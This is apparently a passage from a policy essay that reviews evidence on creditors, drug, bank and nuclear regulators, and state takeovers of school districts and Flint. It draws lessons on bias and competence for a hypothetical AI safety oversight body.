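| Reorganisation (average) | 55 | 20 | 75 |

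The secured lender wants the sale because the sale would repay it in full. If the firm instead owed the lender 100 and owed nothing to anyone else, the lender would get 70 from the sale and 75 on average from reorganising, so it would choose to reorganise. With the same information and skill, the lender makes a better decision when it has more to gain from the firm's recovery.

Ayotte and Morrison's result fits this pattern closely, and they interpret it as a bias towards fire sales, driven by secured creditors. But collateral was not assigned at random, and firms with plenty of it may differ in other ways that make a sale sensible, such as owning buildings that are easy to sell. All the cases also began in a single year, during a recession.

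Antill (2022), in *Do the right firms survive bankruptcy?*, tried to measure how often courts make the wrong choice between liquidating and reorganising a firm. He used the random assignment of judges to estimate a model of what creditors would have recovered from each firm under each outcome. Courts often liquidated firms when reorganisation would have brought creditors more in total, which Antill estimates costs creditors billions of dollars a year. In a 2019 summary of an earlier version of the paper, he reported that courts rarely made the opposite mistake of reorganising a firm that should have been liquidated.

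The harmful liquidations tended to involve 363 sales, which allow managers to sell assets, or the whole firm, without a creditor vote. In the example above, the other creditors would vote against the quick sale. They could also pay the secured lender something between 5 and 10 to accept the reorganisation, which would leave everyone better off. A sale without a vote makes it easier to ignore these creditors. Antill suggests that managers may use these sales to benefit senior lenders, or to get a job with the buyer. If the managers mainly want jobs, they are more at fault than the creditors.

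Antill's findings also bear on competence. He calculated what would have happened if each court had hired a statistician to compare the likely recoveries and recommend an outcome, using only data available at the start of the case. Average recoveries would have been much higher. The decision-makers could therefore have done better without better information about the firms. They either misread the available information or had reasons to act against it.

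These estimates depend on the model, because nobody can observe what a liquidated firm would have paid its creditors if it had survived. They also count only creditors' money and leave out workers and suppliers. Evidence on surviving firms is less encouraging about rescues. *Bankruptcy as Filtering Failure*, which used data on large public bankruptcies from 1981 to 2010, found that bankrupt firms lagged behind their industries by as much just after bankruptcy as just before it. This doesn't contradict Antill, because a firm can lag behind its industry and still be worth more open than closed.

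A firm can be sold quickly for cash without being broken up. In *Conflicts of Interest and Market Illiquidity in Bankruptcy Auctions* (Strömberg, 2000), a study of 205 Swedish firms, the buyers were often the firm's existing managers. These sales often avoided wasteful closures when the firm's assets would have been hard to sell to anyone else. They were also more common when they favoured the bank at the expense of other creditors. A bank acting in its own interest may therefore keep a firm open or close it, depending on which pays the bank more.

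### How borrowers respond to stronger lenders

We can learn something about lenders from how much firms choose to borrow. In 2002 India passed a law that let secured lenders seize and sell collateral without first going to court. This should have made secured loans safer for lenders and therefore cheaper. Vig (2009) explains in a working paper, *Access to Collateral and Corporate Debt Structure*, that one would expect firms to borrow more against collateral as a result.

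Vig's 2013 study found that firms' secured debt and total debt both fell after the Indian reform. Firms also grew more slowly, took shorter loans and held more cash. The changes were greater at firms with a larger share of tangible assets, such as buildings and machines, which lenders could now seize more easily. This comparison matters because a change in the wider economy might have reduced borrowing everywhere, but would not obviously have affected these firms the most.

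The simplest explanation is that firms feared losing their assets too easily and gave up cheaper loans to avoid it. Their extra cash fits this explanation, since cash helps a firm avoid default or pay off an impatient lender. But managers of bad firms may have shared this fear, since a manager who had kept a failing business alive because the courts were slow would also dislike the new law. Some of the lost borrowing may therefore not have hurt the economy.

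Covenants seem to increase investment overall, although Chava and Roberts found a 13% cut at firms that breach them. Adler (2025), in *Financial Covenants, Firm Financing, and Investment*, built a model of firms and lenders and estimated that total investment is 4.7% higher with covenants than without them, even though firms bear some costs in trying to avoid a breach. Covenants may make lenders willing to fund investment that would not otherwise take place.

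The two results are compatible because a covenant breach usually leads to a negotiation, while the Indian law made it easier for lenders to seize a firm's assets. A borrower has more to fear from a biased lender that can seize its factory than from one that will probably waive the breach and limit its spending.

### Getting someone else to run the firm

Banks do not specialize in running their borrowers' businesses, and American law discourages them from trying. A lender that interferes too much in management risks a lender-liability suit, and a bankruptcy court may move its claim behind those of other creditors. Gilson and Vetsuypens, among others, argue in *Creditor Control in Financially Distressed Firms* that these risks, together with restrictions on lenders owning shares, limit how far creditors can intervene before a default. The law therefore gives firms some protection from incompetent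 management by lenders.

Lenders can still influence who manages the firm. A common choice is a chief restructuring officer, an outside specialist who joins a troubled firm to repair its finances and operations. *Private Debt and Corporate Governance* (Baird and Rasmussen, 2006) observes that lenders need not demand such an appointment. They may only have to let the firm know that they will look more favorably on future waiver requests if someone they have worked with before has the job. The clothing company Warnaco hired its restructuring officer from the consulting firm Alvarez & Marsal at its creditors' request.

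To find out how common this is, Nini and colleagues searched company reports for phrases such as "turnaround consultant" and "restructuring advisor". Mentions rose sharply in the quarter after a breach and stayed high for about a year. They call the evidence suggestive because their narrow search missed many appointments and a broader one picked up irrelevant uses of the words.

A restructuring officer supplies the skill that the lender lacks but may not correct the lender's bias, because consultants who hope that lenders will recommend them again have a reason to favour lenders. Baird and Rasmussen present the officer's independence from the existing managers as an advantage for the banks. This independence is useful if the managers are wasting money, but if the lender wants to sell a sound firm, it removes someone who might have objected.

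Lenders can also decide what happens to a firm without running it. A bankrupt firm usually needs a new loan to keep operating, and the lender can attach conditions. Harvard Law School's *Bankruptcy lenders in command* describes research that sorted these loans into three groups. Some leave managers free to decide how to use the bankruptcy, and others set strict deadlines for leaving bankruptcy. The most restrictive loans commit managers to a specific deal that senior creditors have already negotiated, such as a quick auction. A lender can insist on an auction while knowing little about the business, so it can easily use this power or misuse it.

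Some creditors become owners. Roberts and Sufi report that Gilson found in 1990 that banks often became major shareholders or appointed directors when firms restructured their debts, and that more than half of the existing directors lost their seats. *Taking Control Rights Seriously* points out that Chapter 11 turns some creditors into shareholders, with the usual rights of owners, but usually doesn't give creditors authority over the company as creditors. Becoming shareholders changes their interests as well as their powers, because a shareholder benefits from every dollar of a recovery.

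Other creditors set out to acquire the firm, a strategy known as loan-to-own. *How costly is corporate bankruptcy for top executives?* attributes the greater efficiency of Chapter 11 largely to creditor strategies like this one. But a more efficient bankruptcy does not show that the new owners then run the firm well.

More recently, private-credit funds, which lend to companies directly instead of through banks, have taken over some of their borrowers. In 2024, for example, a group of lenders led by Blue Owl took control of Pluralsight, an online training company, from the private equity firm Vista Equity Partners. These funds can own companies more easily than banks can, so they depend less on selling quickly. But they may be tempted to keep a failing company open too long, because a fund that exchanges a bad loan for shares can put off admitting how much it has lost. It is too early to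 tell from individual takeovers like this one whether the funds manage companies well, since a recovery or a failure may take years.

### When creditors add value and when they destroy it

Conflicts of interest seem to do more damage than ignorance, at least in bankruptcy. *Dissecting Bankruptcy Frictions* (Dou, Taylor and colleagues, 2019) estimates that total payouts from American bankruptcies would rise by 4% if no party had private information, and by a further 18% if creditors also had no conflicts of interest. It attributes most of the waste to delay, rather than to too many closures or rescues. Creditors can use up a firm's value by arguing for months over who gets what, even if none of them wants to close it.

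This helps to explain why creditors look so much better in studies of covenant breaches than in studies of bankruptcy. After a breach, the firm is usually still worth much more than its debts. Closing it would lose the lender a customer, and the lender can often get what it wants by restricting the firm's spending. In bankruptcy, there may not be enough money to repay everyone, and each creditor gains by choosing the outcome that favours its own claim.

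Creditor control is most likely to help a firm that has plenty of cash, weak factories outside its main business and managers who are reluctant to close them. It is most likely to do harm when a firm's specialised buildings have no other local users, a quick sale would repay its main lender in full, and its other creditors get no vote. Better information would not change the main lender's preference for a quick sale.

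Changing the lender's stake can correct its bias towards closing firms. British banks often lend under a floating charge, which covers the whole business, including its physical property and future cash flows. If the firm defaults, the bank alone decides whether to close it. The bank has at least as much power to do this as an American secured lender, but less reason to, because its claim includes the future cash flows. Gennaioli and Rossi see the floating charge as a real example of the stake they recommend for a controlling creditor. It helps to explain why creditors in control often reorganise viable firms.

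## Regulators with power to stop: evidence from medicines, banks and a nuclear plant

Lenders take control to protect their own money, so their record is a limited guide to how a body responsible for safety would behave. Regulators of medicines, banks and nuclear plants can stop private firms, and the evidence about them only partly supports the common assumption that a safety body errs towards stopping things. People assume this because the public blames such a body for disasters but seldom for benefits that never arrive.

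### One statistical bar for every disease

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether a company may sell a new drug. It relies mainly on randomised trials, which assign patients by chance to the drug or a placebo. A useless drug sometimes beats the placebo through luck, so the result has to meet a statistical threshold, usually set so that a useless drug has a 2.5% chance of passing. A stricter threshold means fewer wrong approvals but, in a trial of the same size, more rejections of drugs that work.

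Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019), in *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, calculated where the bar should be to minimise the total harm from both mistakes. Their method, Bayesian decision analysis, works as follows:

1. Estimate how much harm each mistake does for a given disease, using data on the disease's burden in the United States. Harm here means damage to patients' health, not financial loss.
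2. Assign a probability that the drug works, before seeing any results.
3. For every possible trial size and bar, add up the expected harm to patients during and after the trial.
4. Choose the size and bar with the lowest total.

A simplified version with a trial of fixed size shows how the best bar depends on the disease. Suppose half of the drugs that reach trials work. The trial produces a score Z, which varies by luck with a standard deviation of 1. Its average is 0 for a useless drug and 2.8 for one that works. The regulator approves the drug if Z is above λ. If a wrong approval does harm A and a wrong rejection does harm R, the expected harm per drug is

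½ × A × P(Z > λ, if the drug is useless) + ½ × R × P(Z < λ, if the drug works).

Raising λ slightly prevents some wrong approvals and causes some wrong rejections. At the best bar these two effects cancel out, which gives

λ = 1.4 + ln(A/R)/2.8.

| Harm from a wrong approval, compared with a wrong rejection | Best chance of approving a useless drug | Chance of rejecting a drug that works |
|---|---|---|
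| One-fifth as much | 20% | 2% |
| The same | 8% | 8% |
| 4.8 times as much | 2.5% | 20% |
| 10 times as much | 1.3% | 28% |

In this example, the conventional bar is right only for a disease in which a wrong approval does nearly five times as much harm as a wrong rejection, and few diseases will have exactly that ratio. In an earlier version of the study under the same title, Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015) calculated the best bar for 25 of the leading causes of death in the United States. Some of their results follow.

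| Disease | Best chance of approving a useless drug | The usual 2.5% is |
|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 27.9% | Too strict |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 16.6% | Too strict |
| Hypertensive heart disease | 8.1% | Too strict |
| Prostate cancer | 1.2% | Too lax |

Only about 1% of patients with the most advanced pancreatic cancer survive for five years, so missing a drug that works may hurt them far more than trying one that fails. Most people with prostate cancer have more to lose from a drug that fails. Requiring weaker statistical evidence for every drug would therefore help the patients with pancreatic cancer and harm most of those with prostate cancer. The FDA has four programmes that speed up the review of drugs for serious conditions, but Montazerhodjat and Lo found no mention of a different statistical threshold in their published descriptions.

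The analysis assumes that every useless drug has side effects, a pessimistic assumption that makes the best bars stricter than they would otherwise be. A more serious weakness is that it treats the proportion of drugs that work as fixed. If 50 of 100 candidate drugs for pancreatic cancer worked, a bar of 27.9% would let through about 14 useless ones and at most 50 good ones. If companies responded to the easier bar by testing more doubtful drugs, so that only 10 in 100 worked, it would let through about 25 useless ones and at most 10 good ones. The study also compares a conventional bar with an ideal one and does not examine the FDA's actual decisions, in which reviewers can consider how severe a disease is.

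The FDA has since issued draft guidance on Bayesian methods in clinical trials. *Considering some anti-Bayesian arguments in the context of FDA draft guidance* (2026) defends the agency's description of the starting probability as pre-study information rather than subjective belief, and notes that designers of conventional trials already use such information to decide how many patients to recruit. Better starting probabilities would help with the second step of the analysis, but they would not settle how much worse one mistake is than the other, which accounts for much of the difference between pancreatic and prostate cancer.

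### Two supervisors for the same bank

Banks chartered by an American state have both a state and a federal supervisor, which take turns examining them on a schedule fixed by law. Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues (2013) used this rotation to compare the two supervisors in *Inconsistent Regulators*. If the same bank's rating tends to fall when federal examiners visit and recover when state examiners do, the bank is unlikely to be the cause, because its health would have to rise and fall on the same schedule.

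In the published version, *Inconsistent Regulators* reports that federal supervisors downgraded banks almost twice as often as state supervisors did, although both applied the same rules. State supervisors partly reversed these downgrades by upgrading banks more often. Banks also reported worse assets, lower profits and more capital when a federal supervisor was in charge, which suggests that federal supervisors made them admit to bad loans and hold a larger cushion against losses.

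This difference doesn't show which supervisor was right. An examiner could avoid every bank failure by closing every bank, so a low failure rate doesn't prove good judgement. Still, Agarwal and colleagues found that more lenient state supervision was associated with more bank failures and lower repayment of government aid. Leniency towards a particular bank also predicted severe trouble at that bank later. These results suggest that the state supervisors were too lax, although Agarwal and colleagues did not estimate the value of any lending or jobs that leniency preserved.

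Agarwal and colleagues found that the gap was related to how much weight supervisors gave to the local economy and, to some extent, to their resources. Concern for the local economy is a source of bias, while a lack of resources mostly makes supervisors less competent, so paying for more state examiners would probably have closed only part of the gap. The study found no support for the most obvious explanation, that state examiners hoped for jobs at the banks they examined.

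The state supervisors' association, CSBS (2012), formally replied to an early draft of the comparison. Two of the four economists who wrote the draft worked at Federal Reserve banks, and the Federal Reserve is one of the federal supervisors being compared. This is a reason to read the comparison carefully, but it does not explain why the banks that state supervisors treated gently were more likely to get into trouble afterwards.

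### Closing failing banks late

A supervisor that has found a problem may still be slow to act on it. Washington Mutual, at the time the largest American bank ever to fail, kept a rating of "fundamentally sound" until six days before it collapsed in 2008. Examiners had spent more than 100,000 hours on the bank in the preceding three years, according to the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. The institute concludes that the examiners had enough information and did not use it.

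In *The Costs of Closing Failed Banks*, Kang, Lowery and Wardlaw (2015) tried to infer from regulators' decisions why they delay closing troubled banks. Closing a bank costs the deposit insurance fund money right away, because the fund repays the depositors. Waiting gives the bank a chance to recover but may increase the eventual bill.

Suppose closing a bank today would cost the fund $100 million. If the regulator waits a year, there is a 30% chance that the bank will recover and cost nothing, and a 70% chance that it will fail and cost $160 million. Waiting costs $112 million on average, so a regulator that cared only about the fund would close the bank. If regulators usually keep such banks open, they may be acting as if closure had another drawback, worth at least $12 million to them. Or they may care less about next year's costs than about this year's. If they discount next year's costs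 by 15%, waiting seems to cost only about $95 million.

Kang and colleagues estimated a more elaborate model of this kind from regulators' actual choices. They found that regulators delayed closures partly to push costs into the future, and partly because they disliked closing very large and very small banks. Political influence also contributed to the delays. Some of this reluctance may be justified, since closing the only bank in a town harms people whose losses never appear in the insurance fund's accounts. Delaying a closure so that a successor has to deal with the costs is much harder to defend.

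### The shutdown order at Davis-Besse

Even a nuclear regulator can be slow to stop a plant, although an accident can do so much harm. In 2001 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) drafted an order to shut down Davis-Besse, a nuclear plant in Ohio, but then let it run for almost seven more weeks.

At Davis-Besse, a steel lid about six inches thick covered the vessel that held the nuclear fuel. Tubes called nozzles passed through the lid. In early 2001, another plant found cracks running around some of its nozzles. Such a crack could make a nozzle shoot out of the lid, letting the cooling water escape. In August the NRC asked the plants most at risk to inspect their nozzles by December 31 or explain why it was safe to wait. An inspection required a shutdown, and FirstEnergy, the company that ran Davis-Besse, wanted to wait until it refuelled the plant at the end of March. Cracks had already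 been found at all six other reactors from the same manufacturer.

The NRC's inspector general (2002), in *NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse Regarding Damage to the Reactor Vessel Head*, reconstructed how the agency changed its mind:

1. On November 16 the head of the NRC's reactor office sent his superiors a draft shutdown order. His covering memo called it "unacceptable" for a plant to run beyond December 31 without the inspections.
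2. On November 27 a senior manager told FirstEnergy about the order and asked what the company could offer instead.
3. The next day the company offered to shut down by February 16, run the reactor slightly cooler and take some other precautions.
4. Between 12 and 16 staff members met to discuss the offer. In a first vote, on whether to accept it, three preferred to issue the order. In a second, on whether an accident was likely before February 16, everyone agreed that it was not.
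5. On November 29 the head of the office accepted the offer.

The second vote set a much lower standard than the law, which let the NRC act whenever it lacked "reasonable assurance" that a plant was safe. An accident with a 1% chance is unlikely, but nobody would consider a reactor with that risk safe. By asking whether they expected an accident, the staff judged which outcome was most probable instead of whether the risk was acceptable.

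FirstEnergy shut the plant down on February 16. In March, workers found that boric acid leaking from the cooling water had eaten a pineapple-sized hole through the lid, leaving only a steel lining about a third of an inch thick that was not designed to withstand the pressure. The NRC later estimated that the plant could have run for another 2 to 13 months before the lid failed.

The inspector general concluded that the delay was due largely to a wish to spare FirstEnergy the cost of an early shutdown. He also criticised the staff for wanting absolute proof of a safety problem. *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, describes this demand as a Catch-22, because the NRC was unwilling to shut down the plant without proof but could get that proof only by shutting it down.

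The commissioners rejected most of these criticisms. Their chairman replied in *Report on NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse* (Meserve, 2003) that the staff had considered costs only after satisfying themselves about safety, and that they had predicted the cracks correctly. He thought it unfair to blame them for the corrosion, which they did not know about when they made the decision.

The NRC's own risk figures help separate bias from ignorance. The agency put the chance that a nozzle would fail at 1 in 50 per year and, using FirstEnergy's figure, the chance that such a failure would damage the reactor core at 1 in 370. Multiplying the two gives an additional risk of core damage of about 1 in 18,500 per year. The NRC estimated the risk for the seven weeks of extra operation at about 1 in 200,000.

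The NRC's guidance generally ruled out changes to a plant's licence that added more than 1 in 100,000 per year to the risk, and the Davis-Besse estimate was more than five times that limit. NRC officials told GAO that the risk was acceptable because it was temporary, and disputed that they had used this estimate. GAO could find no record that supported them.

Yet if the estimated risk of 1 in 200,000 was right, the cut-off rule might have favoured letting the plant run. Suppose that shutting down early would have cost $20 million. The shutdown would then have been worthwhile only if damage to the core did more than $4 trillion of harm.

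But the estimate was wrong because it ignored corrosion. Suppose the corroded lid had a 10% chance of giving way during those weeks. If the chance of core damage after the lid gave way was still 1 in 370, the total risk was 1 in 3,700. The shutdown would then have been worthwhile if core damage did more than $74 billion of harm, which is plausible for an accident that released a lot of radiation. On these figures, the NRC's ignorance of the corrosion mattered more than any wish to spare the company money.

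The NRC could have known more. According to GAO, NRC inspectors knew that boric acid was clogging the plant's air monitors and that the company had cleaned its air coolers 28 times between late 1998 and May 2001, but they did not realise what these signs could mean. The agency considered FirstEnergy a good performer, so it inspected Davis-Besse less and asked fewer questions. Its leakage limit was also too high to catch the problem. It allowed up to one gallon per minute from unidentified sources, and the leak that probably caused the hole was about a fortieth of that.

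FirstEnergy had also misled the agency. According to the Justice Department's *Firstenergy Nuclear Operating Company to Pay $28 Million* (2006), the company admitted that the government could prove its employees had knowingly made false statements to the NRC to keep the plant open.

GAO recommended that the NRC write specific guidance on when to shut down a plant, and the NRC refused. Responding to a draft of GAO's report, the NRC (2004) complained that GAO had not given a balanced account of the agency's actions.

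### Pressures towards strictness and leniency

Fear of blame for a visible disaster makes regulators stricter. Families of patients killed by a drug can blame the agency that approved it, but patients who die because an agency held back a drug that works usually never find out that it could have saved them. Montazerhodjat and Lo note that drugs with severe side effects have reached the market even under the current approval standard, and they find regulators' reluctance to relax it understandable.

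This fear is weaker when the harm would come later or be hard to trace. An official who keeps a failing bank open may have moved to another job by the time it collapses, but the bank's managers, employees and customers will complain immediately if the official closes it.

*Bureaucratic Minimal Squawk Behavior* (Leaver, 2009) models how complaints can make even a public-spirited regulator too lenient. The regulated firm knows more than the public, and it publicises a regulator's mistakes only when they hurt the firm. A regulator who worries about her reputation can therefore avoid having her mistakes exposed by giving the firm what it wants.

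Suppose a regulator thinks there is a 70% chance that ruling against a firm is correct. She values a correct decision at 1 and public exposure of a mistake at −c. If she rules against the firm, there is a 30% chance that she is wrong and the firm exposes her mistake, so her expected value is 0.7 − 0.3c. If she rules for the firm, she has only a 30% chance of being right, but nobody complains if she is wrong, so her expected value is 0.3. She therefore rules for the firm whenever c is above about 1.3, even though she thinks this is probably a mistake.

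Leaver tested the theory on the state commissions that regulate American electricity companies. An earlier version of the paper, *Bureaucratic minimal squawk behaviour*, explains that regulators on short contracts have more reason to protect their reputation because they will soon be looking for another job, so they should be less willing to confront companies. As predicted, commissions whose members served longer terms reviewed companies' rates more often, and households in those states had lower electricity bills. States with longer terms may differ in other ways, so this evidence is only suggestive.

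Leaver's results suggest that short terms are riskier than long ones, contrary to the common view that long terms are dangerous because they give companies time to win regulators over. They also suggest that rotating the members of a safety body every year or two, to keep them independent, could make them more anxious to avoid a quarrel.

The prospect of a legal challenge can have a similar effect. A senior NRC official told the inspector general that litigation is so burdensome that the agency tries to make sure it will win before it acts. An agency with this habit will act in clear cases and hesitate in doubtful ones, and many of the most important safety decisions are doubtful. At Davis-Besse the worry was unnecessary, because FirstEnergy's president had already told the NRC that he would shut the plant down before December 31 if the staff remained unconvinced, and that a phone call would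 be enough.

The deadline also made the order harder to defend. The NRC's staff had chosen December 31 mainly because it gave plants time to arrange inspections. When the commissioners' advisers asked why the plant would be less safe on January 5, the staff had no good answer. Any cut-off on a gradual scale raises this question, and here it distracted the NRC from its earlier finding that it could not be sure the plant was safe.

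### Which pressures an AI safety body would face

Relying on the firm's data is likely to be the most serious problem for an AI safety body. The body could run different tests from the developer's and look for minor warning signs that seem to have an innocent explanation, as the clogged monitors did.

Penalties for false statements would help only if they were large and reasonably certain. The Justice Department said that FirstEnergy's penalty reflected the revenue the company made by misleading the NRC. If a firm gains $20 million from a lie and has a 50% chance of being caught, a $20 million fine still leaves it $10 million ahead on average. The fine would have to exceed $40 million to make lying unprofitable on average. A former FirstEnergy employee also received a light penalty of four months of home confinement and three years of probation, according to the Justice Department's *Former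 FirstEnergy Nuclear Operating Company Employee Sentenced for Lying* (2008).

Complaints would also push an AI safety body towards leniency. A developer whose launch is delayed can tell its customers, investors and the press that the body is to blame. It cannot prove that the model would have done no harm, but if a rival releases a similar model and nothing bad happens, the delay will look like a mistake. If the body wrongly allows a release, it may receive no complaints if the victims cannot trace the harm to a particular model. If they can, as might happen after a large cyberattack, fear of blame would push the body towards caution.

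Economic interests would affect each kind of safety body differently. A government agency might worry about jobs and investment in its region, as state bank supervisors do, or about falling behind another country. A committee within a company has more reason to worry about the company's revenue.

Which way a regulator errs may depend on what happens if it does nothing. A new drug stays off the market until the FDA approves it, and the usual bar is too strict for several deadly diseases. A bank or nuclear plant keeps running until a regulator steps in, and the bank supervisors and the NRC were slow to do so. In each case the regulator's errors tended to preserve the status quo, though three kinds of regulator are too few to prove the point.

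The same safety body could therefore be too strict about new models and too lenient about models already in use. Hesitation keeps a model off the market if the model needs the body's approval to go on sale, but leaves it available if the body has to order a halt or a withdrawal. The SSC has to order a halt to stop a release, so if it hesitates as the NRC did, it will err towards release, however cautious its members are in principle.

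## State takeovers of school districts and of the city of Flint

When a school district's results or finances get too bad, or a city runs out of money, an American state can take power from local elected officials and appoint someone else to govern. This is a harder job than that of the regulators of drugs, banks and nuclear plants, who could stop a firm without having to run it.

### Takeovers across the country

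*Do state takeovers of school districts work?* (Schueler, Lyon and Bleiberg, 2023) counts 139 takeovers over three decades. State leaders cited financial trouble in 68% of them, poor academic results in 46%, and both in some.

Schueler and Bleiberg (2022), in *Evaluating Education Governance*, studied how the 35 takeovers between 2011 and 2016 affected learning. They compared the change in test scores in each district with the change over the same period in similar districts in the same state that kept their elected boards. If scores rise by 2 points after a takeover but by 3 points in the similar districts, the takeover seems to have reduced the gain by 1 point.

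Schueler and Bleiberg found that state takeovers had no academic benefit on average. English scores dipped in the first few years, but by the fourth year there was no effect, according to Chalkbeat's *Struggling schools don't get a boost from state takeovers, study shows*. There was no clear effect on maths scores. A later study by Schueler of 45 takeovers makes it unlikely that the states just needed more time. Chalkbeat reports that scores in those districts, if anything, edged downwards.

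Results varied widely around the average. Camden in New Jersey and Lawrence in Massachusetts improved after their takeovers, while East St. Louis in Illinois and Chester Upland in Pennsylvania fell further behind. Some of this variation is probably chance, since the scores of any 35 districts would diverge over several years. But takeovers also did the least good in districts where achievement had been higher to begin with, perhaps because the state had fewer obvious failings to correct. This is an argument for setting the trigger at a low level of achievement, though there are exceptions. Texas took over Houston's schools in 2023, a year after giving the district a B grade, and test scores there have since risen.

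States have done better with money. The published version of *How State Takeovers of School Districts Affect Education Finance, 1990 to 2019* (Lyon, Bleiberg and Schueler, 2024) covers 104 takeovers and finds that annual spending rose by roughly $2,000 per pupil. Most of the increase went on employee benefits and old debts, which may explain why pupils gained so little from it. Long-run solvency improved on average, but not in districts with mostly Black pupils, even though states are more likely to take over these districts than others with similar results.

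### How Lawrence improved

Lawrence is a poor industrial city north of Boston, where about 80% of pupils grew up speaking a language other than English. In 2011 its school district had one of the five lowest shares of pupils judged proficient in Massachusetts, and the state put it in the lowest category, which allowed a takeover. In January 2012 the state appointed a receiver, Jeffrey Riley, who had been a teacher, a principal and a deputy superintendent in Boston. He gained all the powers of the superintendent and the elected school committee. He could also alter the teachers' union contract, lengthen the school day and make all staff reapply for their jobs.

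*Can States Take Over and Turn Around School Districts?* (Schueler, Goodman and Deming, 2017) compared Lawrence with other Massachusetts districts where most pupils came from low-income families. It followed individual pupils over time, so an influx of stronger pupils could not explain the results. The table gives the paper's preferred estimates in standard deviations, a measure of how widely pupils' scores are spread.

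| | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|
| Maths | 0.18 | 0.29 |
| English | 0.01 | 0.07 |

A gain of 0.29 would lift a pupil from the middle of the state's rankings to about the 61st percentile. Lawrence's pupils started about 0.76 below the state average in maths, so the gain closed more than a third of that gap in two years. The gain in English is small enough to be due to chance. Attendance and graduation did not get worse, which suggests that the schools did not raise maths scores by neglecting everything else. Extra money does not explain the gains, because spending per pupil grew no faster than in the rest of the state.

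Riley used his powers selectively. He replaced 36% of principals in the first year, but he removed only about 8% of teachers and did not make them all reapply for their jobs. He cut central office spending by $6.6 million over two years and passed money and decisions to the schools. The best schools could continue as they saw fit, while outside operators took over some of the weakest. He gave one school to the teachers' union to run.

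The district also ran week-long classes during school holidays, in which selected teachers taught one subject to groups of 10 to 12 struggling pupils. Those who attended the maths classes in the first year gained 0.31 in maths, about twice as much as other pupils in Lawrence. The gains in English came entirely from pupils who attended the English classes. The classes cost around $800 per pupil, which looks cheap for these gains, but principals chose who attended and may have picked pupils who were about to improve anyway. In the second year, pupils who attended the maths classes also did better in English, although they had taken the English test before those classes. The maths classes cannot have caused that gain, so at least part of it reflects which pupils the principals picked.

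Schueler calls the leaders' approach a "third way", according to Harvard Kennedy School's *New Research Examines Lessons From Lawrence's School District Turnaround*. The approach included giving some schools more freedom than others, choosing staff carefully, and getting early results with as little disruption as possible. Riley had the legal power to impose a single plan on every school, and the description suggests that he did well partly because he left much of that power unused.

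### Trying to repeat it

Massachusetts later took over two more districts, Holyoke and Southbridge. In Springfield, the threat of a takeover led the city to put a group of schools under a new board of three local officials and four members chosen by the state. Schueler, Nigro and Wang compared all four places in *Can States Sustain and Replicate School District Improvement?* The table shows the average effects of the three full takeovers, in standard deviations.

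| District | Years studied | Maths | English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawrence | 7 | +0.21 | No clear effect |
| Holyoke | 4 | −0.22 | −0.06 |
| Southbridge | 3 | −0.22 | −0.16 |

Each of the three takeovers made a considerable difference in maths, but the figures average only about −0.08 because gains and losses partly offset each other. Springfield's results were mostly positive, although its schools may already have been improving.

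These takeovers all happened in one state under one law, so the skill of the state's education department cannot fully explain the differences. Schueler and colleagues point out that the leaders in Lawrence and Springfield shared real power with local people. Principals controlled much of their own budgets and staffing, and teams of teachers helped decide how each school worked. Local staff had less say in Holyoke and Southbridge. An outsider needs to know less about the schools if it leaves decisions to people who know them, so this explanation fits the economic models in which a less informed party does better by delegating.

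But four places are too few to settle the matter, and other explanations are plausible. Southbridge's first receiver went on leave after a year, and the district had had seven superintendents in the six years before the takeover. According to CommonWealth Beacon's *State exit from Holyoke puts spotlight on underwhelming takeover record*, teacher turnover rose most in Holyoke and Southbridge, where local leaders said they struggled to recruit, whereas Lawrence could draw on teachers from the Boston area. A receiver in Holyoke who copied Lawrence exactly might still have failed for lack of good teachers.

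Pham, Henry and colleagues compared two ways Tennessee tried to improve its weakest schools. Schools in zones run by local districts improved, while those moved into a state-run district did not. The state-run schools in every group studied also lost many staff. This is further evidence for local control, or at least for keeping experienced staff.

These studies probably miss one benefit of takeovers, because they measure only what happens in districts that lose control. A district that fears a takeover may improve in order to avoid one, much as a manager may work harder to avoid a harsh creditor. Springfield accepted its new board to avoid a takeover.

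### Who decided in Flint

Michigan took control of Flint, a city of about 100,000 people, in December 2011 because of the city's finances. Governor Rick Snyder's administration appointed a series of emergency managers, who took over the powers of the mayor and the city council. Their task was to balance the budget.

Flint had bought treated water from Detroit for decades and planned to save money by joining a new pipeline from Lake Huron. The council voted for the pipeline in March 2013, but it would not be ready for several years. In the meantime, the city began taking water from the Flint River in April 2014. The Flint Water Advisory Task Force, a panel that Snyder set up to investigate, concluded in its final report of March 2016 that the emergency managers, not locally elected officials, had decided to use the river.

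The river water was more corrosive than Detroit's, and the city did not add the chemicals that stop pipes from corroding. Lead from old pipes therefore got into the drinking water. Federal rules required the treatment, but the Michigan Department of Environmental Quality (MDEQ) had told the city that it could collect a year of test results before starting it.

Warnings came from several directions:

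1. Shortly before the switch, a supervisor at Flint's water plant told MDEQ that the plant was not ready.
2. Residents soon complained about the water's colour and smell, and about rashes.
3. In October 2014 General Motors stopped using the water at an engine plant because it corroded metal parts. Senior advisers to the governor suggested returning to Detroit's water that month, but the emergency manager considered it too expensive.
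4. In January 2015 Detroit offered to reconnect the city without a connection fee, and Flint's managers declined.
5. In March 2015 the council voted 7–1 to return to Detroit's water. The emergency manager, Gerald Ambrose, called the vote "incomprehensible" and said that the change would cost more than $12 million a year.

The next month Ambrose signed a state loan agreement that barred Flint from returning to Detroit's water without the state's approval. The city switched back in October 2015, after a local paediatrician, Mona Hanna-Attisha, showed that the share of young children with high levels of lead in their blood had roughly doubled.

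The task force assigned primary responsibility for the contamination to MDEQ, which had misread the federal rules on lead and dismissed people who raised concerns. It also faulted the emergency managers and observed that managers hired to repair a city's finances often lack expertise in the city's other functions. Since the state controlled both MDEQ and the managers, the task force held the state government primarily accountable.

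In 2016, the inspector general of the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) found that the agency had the authority and enough information to issue an emergency order in June 2015, seven months before it did. In 2017, the Michigan Civil Rights Commission traced the crisis partly to systemic racism and called for changes to the emergency manager law. Prosecutors charged two of the former managers, but the courts threw out the cases over the procedure used to indict them, so neither manager went to trial.

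### A bias that points at the wrong harm

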